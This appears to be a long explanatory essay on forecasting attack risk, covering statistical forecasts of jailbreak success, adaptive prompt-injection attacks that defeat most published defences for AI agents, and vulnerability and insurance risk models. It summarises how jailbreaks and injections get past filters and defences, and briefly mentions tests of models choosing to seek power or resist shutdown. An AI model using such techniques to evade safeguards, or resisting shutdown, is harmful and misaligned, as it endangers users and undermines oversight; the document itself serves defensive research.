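ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous request. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

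ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test. To forecast the worst of n requests, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and find the score at which the line reaches it. Because a is negative, this is the same as saying that

−ln(worst p among n requests) ≈ C × n^(1/a)

where C is a constant, so the left side shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The power of ten has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps doing so, the forecasts are:

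| Number of requests | Power of ten | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would probably see no harmful answers, but could still forecast that a much larger set would contain a request that gets a harmful answer one time in 60.

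To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too high are safer for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

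The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one power of ten, the rest must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating any answers. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each request and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

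The method also works where there is no attacker. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for ordinary uses of a model, such as sales or medical advice, and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or resist being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. Answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what a model would do, but these forecasts of an accident rate are quite good.

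All of this assumes, as Jones and colleagues state, that the test requests and the later requests come from the same distribution and that the attackers do not adapt. In the test on dangerous substances, one model wrote all the requests for a substance from the same prompt and received no feedback on which ones had worked. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their requests to the model they are attacking.

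They came closest to dropping these assumptions when they used the method to choose between two models for writing attacks, one cheaper but less effective. The forecasts picked the more cost-effective model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. However, they needed at least 100 sample requests from each model, and a defender rarely has a sample of an attack that nobody has used yet.

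### Repeating the same attack

An attacker can also make many attempts at the same goal. Suppose an attacker has a list of harmful requests, tries a jailbreak up to 100 times on each, and gets a harmful answer to 60% of them. If every request were equally difficult, 1,000 attempts on each would leave 0.4¹⁰ of them unanswered, for a success rate of 99.99%. But the 40% still unanswered after 100 attempts are likely to be the difficult ones, so the true rate will be lower.

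In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow for this by giving each request its own chance of success per attempt, θ. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that survive N attempts is then

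E[(1 − θ)^N] ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. If testers have already measured the success rate after n attempts, they can cancel out C:

success after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

With an exponent α of 0.4, a 60% success rate after 100 attempts implies that 1,000 attempts will succeed on

1 − 0.4 × (100/1,000)^0.4 ≈ 0.84

or 84% of the requests. To reach 95%, the attacker would need about 18,000 attempts per request. A smaller exponent means that more of the requests are nearly hopeless. If α were 0.2, 1,000 attempts would succeed on only 75%.

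In real tests, the success rate also rose more slowly with repeated attempts than the first attempt would suggest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes results that Anthropic published for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 when it was writing software. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If every case had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, the 4.7% rate would have risen to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

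Feng and colleagues tested their formula on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attacks, two target models and two judges, which are programs that decide whether an answer is harmful. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000. Over the 12 combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 results average 1.66, which is also the figure in the abstract.)

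A simpler method, which took each request's chance of success to be the share of attempts that had worked so far, had an average error of 12.04 points. If a request has failed in all 100 attempts, this method gives it no chance of ever succeeding, which is the mistake the 3/n rule is meant to prevent.

The exponent belongs to a particular combination of attack, model and judge. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges:

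| Attack | Forecast success after 1,000 attempts | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Text augmentation | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 99.7% | 99.97% |

Each forecast is close to the result for its own attack. But a developer who had tested only ADV-LLM would have forecast 74.3% and been wrong by almost 26 percentage points if attackers had used Jailbreak-R1. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Text augmentation was less successful than ADV-LLM on a single attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

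The judge can distort the results too. If a judge randomly labels one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success over 1,000 failed attempts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when a judge had to label an answer harmful ten times in a row instead of once. When they removed the randomness from the judge, the drop disappeared. They used a very small set of requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, a formula like the one from Feng and colleagues could forecast the judge's verdicts accurately and still overstate how many harmful answers an attacker would get.

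### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Designers of language model defences often test them with a static attack, a fixed set of malicious texts that usually predates the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

Three of the defences add to or rearrange the model's instructions, and three retrain the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate program to filter out suspicious text, and two rely on a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Some were automated methods that revised a text according to how the system responded, and others came from people. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated methods sometimes got a high score without achieving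 the goal.

The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 2% for a static attack and 96% for an adaptive one.

Eight of the defences were for AI agents that use tools such as email and calendars. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, and allowed an automated search up to 800 attempts on each scenario. These are the success rates for two of the models they used, with seven of the defences and with none:

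| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
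| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack succeeded in none of the 80 scenarios against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. By the 3/n rule, its true success rate would be below about 4%. That limit is reasonable for the same attack in similar scenarios, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

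A static test can still give a useful warning. Nasr and colleagues tested 32 combinations of model and defence on AgentDojo, including models with no added defence. In the 13 where the static attack succeeded at least 15% of the time, the adaptive attack succeeded at least 82% of the time. In the 12 where the static attack never succeeded, the adaptive rate ranged from 47% to 89%. A bad static result therefore predicted a worse adaptive one, but a static success rate of zero predicted very little about the adaptive rate. Eight of those 12 combinations used GPT-5 Mini, so other models might give a different range.

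The gap between static and adaptive attack success rates varies too much for developers to correct a static result by adding or multiplying by a standard amount. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks on several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, GPT-5 Mini, the static rate was zero and the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Doubling the static rate would have worked quite well for the first model, but would have given an estimate of zero for GPT-5 Mini.

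### What people could do

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. On 29 scenarios that the automated search had also attempted, participants succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%.

The 100% figure treats all the participants as one attacker, who succeeds if any of them does. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated search. The comparison also slightly favors the human attackers, because many people tried each scenario independently while the search ran only once on each.

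Most individual submissions failed. In one scenario, 11.1% of the submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without a defence, but only 0.4% succeeded with MELON. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance, an attacker would need about 170 attempts for an even chance of success. MELON evidently made this attack much harder but did not prevent it.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had a large amount of computing power, because they were asking whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. They warn that their figures should not be used to rank the defences, since they followed each designer's own test procedure and the procedures differed.

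The 12 defences were not a random sample either. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because attacks on them could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. They considered such systems suitable for only a limited range of tasks. The results are strong evidence against trusting static tests, but they do not show that every type of defence will fail.

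### The earlier record with image classifiers

Defences against adversarial examples had already failed repeatedly against new attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. The next year, they and Anish Athalye examined nine new defences and found that seven worked mainly by hiding information that the usual attacks needed. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more, even though the designers had tried to use adaptive attacks in their own tests.

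The main exception was adversarial training that kept searching for new alterations. Training on a fixed set of old attacks had failed for images, and Nasr and colleagues found that it also failed for language models.

This history supports a rough forecast that a defence that has passed only static tests will probably fail once skilled people study it. The forecast extrapolates from old attack methods to new ones, and it has held up well across images and text. But it doesn't include how often attacks will succeed or when the defence will fail. It may also be too pessimistic, because researchers tend to examine defences they expect to break and may be less likely to publish when they fail to break them.

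### Stronger models on both sides

By the autumn of 2026, some models had become very resistant to known attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from an earlier public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant prompt injection was solved.

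They built 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an AI agent take one harmless action that has nothing to do with its task. A group of 16 AI agents worked together on the attacks. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test with different models running the attacking agents. The table gives the share of scenarios in which three target models resisted 150 attempts:

| Model running the attack | Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted | Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted | Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
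|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79% | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31% | 34% | 87% |

The three Flash attackers had such similar results that a tester would have had little reason to think the attacker's ability mattered. A forecast based on those results would have put Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to the next attacker at around 70%, about twice the true figure. Gemini 4 Argon never failed against the three Flash attackers, but it failed in 13 scenarios against an attacker as capable as itself.

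Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13 of 100 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 34 after 320. The formula from Feng and colleagues assumes that attempts are independent. Under that assumption, the rate of new failures cannot rise, because the easiest scenarios tend to be broken first. A constant rate would have produced about 28 failures after 320 attempts. The higher figure could mean that the agents were learning from one another, since they could share notes and see each other's best results. It could also be chance, since there were only 100 scenarios.

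These figures probably overstate the danger to someone using Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards outside the model, and a model might follow a harmless instruction but refuse a harmful one. In a separate test, they left the normal safeguards on and made up to 25 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had resisted almost none of Gemini 4 Argon's attacks, failed in six of the 80. That test used a different attacker, GLM-5.3, so the safeguards may account for only part of the difference.

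### Defences that held in 2026

Several defences did better when they relied less on the model's own judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defences meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held, a filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

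Because the filter blocked all 15,000 attempts, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 0.02%, but only for more attacks from the same automated attacker. The rule also assumes independent attempts, and these were not independent because the attacker learned from its failures. Blocking them all is therefore more impressive than blocking 15,000 repetitions of old attacks.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks every action an AI agent tries to take against a set of rules. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and ran the experiment three times. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they designed specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

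An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the standard attack, so a properly adaptive attacker should never do worse than a static one. The 2.6% figure therefore shows that the specially designed attack was weak. If the attacker had used whichever attack worked better in each of the three settings tested (banking, office messaging and general office work), the average success rate would have been about 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the attack to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to follow it.

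They describe their result as consistent with the idea that fixed rules outside the model are harder to defeat, but not as proof of it. They tried only one handmade attack on one weak model, their work has not been peer reviewed, and they work for a company that builds tools of this kind. With Progent, the share of tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

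A low attack success rate can mean that a system has stopped working. *MINE* (2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious passages from a document before the model uses it. The paper compares this defence with others under an attack it built to evade its own filter. MELON, one of the other defences, also had a low attack success rate, but with it the model answered only 9.8% of the questions correctly on one set of documents. With MINE, the model answered 85.5% correctly on the same set and 4.8% of the attacks got through, though 23.2% got through on another set.

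Those tests were adaptive, but the defence's designers also designed the attack. Nasr and colleagues encourage this because designers are often well placed to find weaknesses in their own work. It is a sensible first step, though Tramèr's results with image classifiers suggest that outsiders will often find weaknesses the designers missed.

### Testing a forecast across methods

A developer can reasonably use the formulas from Jones and colleagues and from Feng and colleagues to forecast what will happen when the same process produces many more requests or attempts. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for increases of up to a thousandfold, and Feng and colleagues mostly for tenfold increases. Neither team tested forecasts for an attack method that was missing from the data. The errors are large where other results allow a comparison, as with ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 or the Flash models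 and Gemini 4 Argon.

In a better test, one team could measure several attack methods against a defence, then publish in advance an 80% range for the success rate of a method it had not seen. Another team would receive a full description of the defence and develop a new attack, using an agreed number of attempts and amount of computing power. Both teams would need to use the same scenarios, and people would need to check the successful attacks so that a judge's mistakes were not counted as successes.

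Suppose researchers repeated this for 30 defences, including some that work outside the model. If the ranges were sound, about 24 of them should contain the measured success rate. The chance that 18 or fewer would contain it is only about 1%, so that result would be strong evidence that the forecasts did not carry over to new methods. If about 24 ranges contained it, developers would have their first good reason to extrapolate from one method to another, at least for attacks that researchers invent.

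Researchers could save effort by starting with data they already have, hiding the results for one attack method and trying to predict them from the others. For defences such as Progent, testing against a stronger attack is more urgent. Narisetty and colleagues propose two experiments that they have not yet run. One would use automated optimisation to attack an agent whose internal workings the attacker can see. The other would test whether an attacker can do harm using only actions that the rules allow.

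## Are real attacks regular enough to predict?

Researchers in a laboratory can try the same attack 1,000 times just to find out whether it works. A criminal also needs the attack to make money, so many attacks that succeed in tests may never happen in practice. The need for profit makes real attacks somewhat regular, and defenders use this regularity to forecast which software flaws attackers will exploit and how many insurance claims to expect.

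### Which flaws attackers exploit

MITRE, which runs the public CVE list of software flaws, added 25,068 flaws to it in 2022. A typical company fixes only about 15% of its open flaws in a month, so it must choose which to fix first. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores every day.

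*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. The system uses 1,477 facts about each software flaw, including its age, the maker of the software, the words in its description, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. Network sensors and decoy computers supply the record of past attacks. The system uses these data to build a series of decision trees, which sort flaws by one fact after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Published exploit code influenced the scores more than any other group of facts.

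The scores change daily as new facts arrive, but the developers retrain the model only occasionally. They trained the third version on a year of attacks ending in October 2022 and tested it on attacks that December. They had also tried training on six months, two years and three years of data. The choice made little difference, so attackers' habits were evidently fairly stable over that period.

A defender who uses EPSS sets a cut-off and fixes the flaws that score above it. Precision is the share of those flaws that attackers exploit in the next 30 days, and coverage is the share of all exploited flaws that score above the cut-off. The figures for version 4 come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, and the others from Jacobs and colleagues' test:

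| Version | Scores first published | Flaws above the cut-off | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | 2.9% | 43% | 31.1% |
| 2 | March 2022 | 4% | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| 3 | March 2023 | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| 4 | March 2025 | 6% | 47% | about 75% |

Version 3 scored about 6,700 of 192,035 flaws above its cut-off. Attackers exploited about 5,300 of these and about 2,500 of the flaws below it. Version 4 had lower precision, but its cut-off was also lower, so this does not mean that it is worse. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that version 3 had a precision of only 50% when its cut-off was low enough to give 80% coverage.

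Companies often rank flaws by severity instead, on a 0-to-10 scale called CVSS. Fixing every flaw rated 7 or higher would also cover about 75% of the exploited flaws, but companies would have to fix half of all flaws, and attackers would exploit only 6% of those in the next month.

FIRST began publishing version 5 of EPSS on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score for how well each version ranks exploited flaws above the rest, but gives no precision or coverage at a particular cut-off. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. On data from May 4, 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514. This is a considerable improvement, but the developers measured it themselves and reported only one date. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not share the data, model or source code behind EPSS, which makes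 it hard for outsiders to repeat such tests.

### Old attacks and new ones

Much of this accuracy probably comes from attacks that continue. In six and a half years, the sensors behind version 3 recorded attacks on 12,243 flaws, and about 65% of those flaws (nearly 8,000) were under attack in December 2022 alone. The Cyentia Institute found that 38% of attempts were aimed at flaws more than ten years old. A forecast that these attacks will continue can be accurate without giving much warning of new ones.

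Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) gave version 4 a harder test in *Ties at the Top*. They took each flaw's score 30 days after publication and selected the top 5%. They excluded flaws already in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list kept by the US government's cybersecurity agency, and counted how many of the rest were added to it in the next 180 days.

Of 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, 40 entered the catalogue, and 16 of those had been among the 5% selected by EPSS score. Selecting 5% at random would have caught two on average. Selecting by severity score caught five, and could have caught at most nine with the luckiest choice among flaws with the same score. For the first quarter of 2026, selecting by EPSS score caught three out of 11 and selecting by severity score caught four, but these numbers are too small to show which method was better.

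EPSS therefore gives information about new attacks, though it missed 24 of the 40 flaws. Its 40% coverage is not directly comparable with the 75% in the developers' own test, because the catalogue is a much narrower record than the sensor data. In December 2022, the catalogue contained only 5.9% of the flaws that the sensors detected under attack.

New evidence can also change a score quickly. One flaw published on December 19, 2025 had a score of 3.5% a week later and 63.8% after 30 days, and it entered the catalogue in March. A company that checked the score only in the first week would have had little warning.

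### Why most weaknesses go unused

Only about 6% of published flaws have ever shown signs of attack. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives an economic explanation for why most internet users also seem to come to no harm in a given year. Far more people would be victims if attackers always found the weakest point, but an attacker who targets millions of people cannot study each of them. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the dogs' names for a million users would cost far more than the information is worth.

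Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the condition that an attacker who wants money has to meet:

average gain per attempt − average cost per attempt > 0

An attacker's average gain per user includes failed attempts. If one user in 10,000 would lose £2,000 to a fraud and the rest would lose nothing, the average gain is 20p. It is well worth sending everybody an email that costs a hundredth of a penny, but not worth spending five minutes on each person, even though the weakness exists in both cases.

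The cost of an attack also includes turning access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive stolen money and send it on by a method the bank cannot reverse. A mule is useful for only one or two transfers. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

An attacker could save money by approaching only the most promising victims, but he first has to recognize them. Let d be the share of people who would be profitable to attack, and let T be the lowest success rate at which the attack pays. When d is small, he needs a clue for which

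share of profitable victims with the clue ÷ share of other people with the clue ≥ T ÷ d

If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attempt in 20 has to succeed, the clue must be 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Herley compares this with mammograms, which detect about 94% of cancers and give false alarms for about 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of only 14.5. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attackers who put effort into each victim need a few people to hold most of the value, and need to be able to identify them.

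This is a good argument against assuming that criminals will use every weakness. Herley limits it to attacks for money, and it does not apply to an attacker who wants to cause damage or steal secrets and does not need to make a profit.

### Insurance claims and shared losses

Insurers have better records of some losses than the police do, because a victim has to report a loss to claim for it. These records can support estimates of how often insured firms of a given size and industry make ordinary claims, and how much those claims cost. The estimates are less reliable for uninsured firms, which may have weaker security.

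Even ordinary claims can change quickly. In the United States, losses on cyber policies rose from less than half of premiums in 2019 to about two-thirds in 2020, as ransomware became more damaging. By 2022 losses had fallen below half of premiums again, after insurers raised prices and demanded better security. An insurer relying on 2019 claims would have set its 2020 prices too low.

A bigger difficulty is that one attack can affect many policyholders at once. Suppose that an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a £100,000 claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect 100 claims costing £10 million, and the number will be between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20. Now add a 2% yearly chance that a self-spreading program hits one client in five, causing another 2,000 claims. The expected loss becomes

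£10 million + 0.02 × £200 million = £14 million

The insurer has an 82% chance of seeing no such attack in ten years. It would then estimate its yearly loss at about £10 million, from records that include no £200 million loss. Taking on ten times as many clients would make the ordinary claims easier to predict, but the shared attack would still cost about 20 times as much as a normal year. As with the two backup pumps, a rare shared cause adds far more risk than one would expect from the individual failure rates.

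NotPetya was an attack of this kind. In June 2017, attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Infected computers displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying. Several governments blamed the Russian military, which did not need to profit from the attack.

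Cyber-insurance records understate the losses from NotPetya, because some of the largest claims, including Merck's, were made under property policies. Some insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. An analyst estimating the chance of another such attack would have very few comparable events to work from, and would have to consider what governments might want to do as well as how often they had done it.

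### Patterns in terrorist attacks

Terrorist attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, but large collections of them also show regular patterns. Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2007 that the death tolls of the more severe attacks since 1968 roughly followed a power law:

P(at least x deaths) ≈ C × x^(−1.4)

where C is a constant. An attack that kills at least 100 people is therefore about 25 times rarer than one that kills at least ten, and an attack that kills at least 1,000 is another 25 times rarer.

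Clauset and Ryan Woodard later used this kind of pattern to estimate the probability that at least one attack as deadly as those of September 11, 2001 would occur between 1968 and 2007. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%. These probabilities are high enough to suggest that a forecaster could have taken such a death toll seriously without thinking of the World Trade Center or hijacked aircraft, but no one could have used the same calculation to work out which building to protect.

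In a study of nearly 400 groups active between 1968 and 2008, however, Clauset and Gleditsch found that groups tended to attack more often as they became larger and more experienced. A constant rate estimated from a growing group's first few attacks would therefore be too low. The severity of each attack did not depend on the group's size or experience, so there was no reason to expect a new group's attacks to be less deadly.

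Other researchers have found that attacks come in clusters. Gentry White, Michael Porter and Lorraine Mazerolle modelled attacks in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand by assuming that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. Claude Berrebi and Darius Lakdawalla studied attacks in Israel between 1949 and 2004 and found that a long quiet period was a sign of lower risk in most places, but of higher risk in important ones such as regional and national capitals. The surgeons' 3/n rule gives the same result for a quiet record everywhere, so a defender who applied it to a capital could draw the wrong conclusion.

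### One firm among many

An EPSS score can be accurate and still give a poor estimate of one firm's risk. It covers any attempt that the sensors detect, even if the attempt fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. A score of 90% means somebody somewhere will very probably try the attack, not that a particular firm has a 90% chance of a break-in. According to Cyentia Institute, attacks on fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than 10% of organisations.

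Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining scores to find the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of the flaws on a device. If a device has 20 flaws with a score of 5% each, and the attacks are independent, the result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This is still the chance of an attack on one of those flaws anywhere the sensors monitor. To estimate the danger to the device, the firm would also need to know how widely attackers search, whether they can reach the device and whether anyone is particularly interested in the firm.

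The difference matters most against a targeted attacker. Suppose a firm has 100 flaws that criminals are currently exploiting, and EPSS leads it to fix 75. This should reduce its exposure to mass attacks, but someone determined to break into that firm still has 25 known ways to try. The attacker may also have methods that EPSS cannot score, because it covers only published flaws. Most of the sensors recognize attacks by known signatures, so they too can miss a new method. They are also better at detecting attacks over the internet than attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment.

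Jacobs and colleagues also considered whether attackers might respond to EPSS by switching to flaws with low scores. In 2023, they knew of no evidence that this was happening. One possible reason, based on Herley's economics, is that a criminal gang loses only one target out of thousands when a single firm fixes a high-scoring flaw, so it has no reason to change its methods. That firm can treat the forecast almost as a static distribution. If most firms fixed the same flaws, the gang would have to look elsewhere, and the forecast would become less accurate because firms had followed it. If attacks on ten-year-old flaws still succeed, defenders are probably a long way from this point, but the sensors record only attempts.

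### When attacks become cheaper

Past frequencies also reflect what attackers could afford at the time. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, describes a simple model from a 2025 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others on how large language models might change the economics of attacks:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

If a specialist program has 500 users, each worth $20 to a criminal, attacking all of them is worth $10,000. The attack would lose money if it took $50,000 of skilled work to develop. If AI reduced that cost to $1,000, the attack would become profitable, even though neither the program nor its users had changed. A lack of attacks during the years when they were too expensive would therefore be almost no help in predicting future attacks.

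Attack rates could rise suddenly. Suppose that one victim in 10,000 is profitable, as in the example, and AI makes every part of an attack 20 times cheaper, including turning access into money. One success in 400 attempts is now enough, so the attacker needs a clue that is 25 times as common among profitable victims as among the others. A test as good as a mammogram, with its ratio of 14.5, would still lose him money. If attacks become 100 times cheaper, he needs a ratio of only five, and the same test would let him attack 94% of the profitable victims. Criminals could make the test more selective, so real attack rates might rise more gradually. But a flat rate during the first twentyfold fall in cost would not be good evidence that the next fivefold fall was harmless. If the shortage of money mules remained, it would hold the rate down.

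Figures from 2026 show a large rise in the discovery of software flaws, but not yet a matching rise in their exploitation. SecurityBrief reports that FIRST linked part of the rise in published flaws to AI. Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, attributed the rise to people's greater ability to find flaws rather than to less secure software. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reports that the number of flaws with confirmed exploitation or an EPSS score above 10% had stayed largely flat.

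This is some evidence against an immediate surge in attacks, but it was too early in July 2026 to be confident. Cyentia Institute found that half of the flaws that attackers eventually exploit are first attacked within about 139 days of publication, so attacks on many of the flaws published that spring would not yet have had time to appear. EPSS scores may also be slow to reflect a change in attackers' preferences, because the model is trained on earlier attacks.

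Counts of exploited flaws also do not measure everything that AI might change. Criminals could use the same flaws against many more victims, or write more convincing fraudulent emails, which require no software flaw. Experts consulted by Murray and colleagues tried to estimate such effects. Laboratory tests can reveal a jump in AI ability sooner than these counts can, as they did with Gemini 4 Argon, but they do not show how many criminals will use that ability.

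### Which questions past frequencies answer

Past frequencies are most useful for questions about large numbers of attackers over fairly short periods. They can help an insurer estimate next year's ordinary claims, or a security team decide which published flaws to fix this month. They also show which kinds of attack are common and roughly how much rarer the severe ones are. How long they stay useful depends on how quickly conditions change. Empirical Security reported that version 3 of EPSS became only slightly less accurate over two years, whereas insurers' 2019 claims were a poor guide after one year.

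Statistics on past attacks cannot give a reliable probability that a particular attacker will target a particular firm, or a date for the next attack like NotPetya. By themselves, they are also not enough to predict how attackers will respond to a new defence or to tools that make attacks much cheaper. A hospital, for example, could reasonably use EPSS to decide which vulnerabilities to fix next, but should not treat a low score as a reason to leave its only backup connected to the same network as the systems it backs up.

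## Can the worst case be defined, and what does guarding against it cost?

The main reason to guard against the worst attack is that past attacks are a poor guide to how attackers will respond to a new defence. Decision theorists complain that this approach can make a defender much too cautious. Security researchers object on more practical grounds that nobody can list everything an attacker might do, that protection tends to make systems less accurate or less helpful, and that nobody can confirm by observation that a system has enough of it.

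### Attackers who ignore the rules

A worst-case guarantee covers only the attacks that the threat model permits, which for image classifiers are usually slight changes to a photo that the attacker did not choose. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether any real attacker would have to follow these rules. They looked for a product or service that someone would want to attack and that required changes too small for people to detect, but they found no compelling example. The cases they did find gave the attacker more freedom:

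| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image or video, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks genuine | Wearing a disguise that fools a face scanner without alarming the guards |
| Anything that carries a particular payload | Sending spam, or a virus that still runs |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

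People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind an odd border around the picture, so pirates can crop a video heavily or film a television screen. A detector with a perfect guarantee against tiny changes in colour might miss these copies.

Researchers often justify the standard rules with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a subtle alteration takes a lot of skill to design and may not work on a real car's software, whereas anyone can knock the sign down or cover it with a bag. Wind also blows signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

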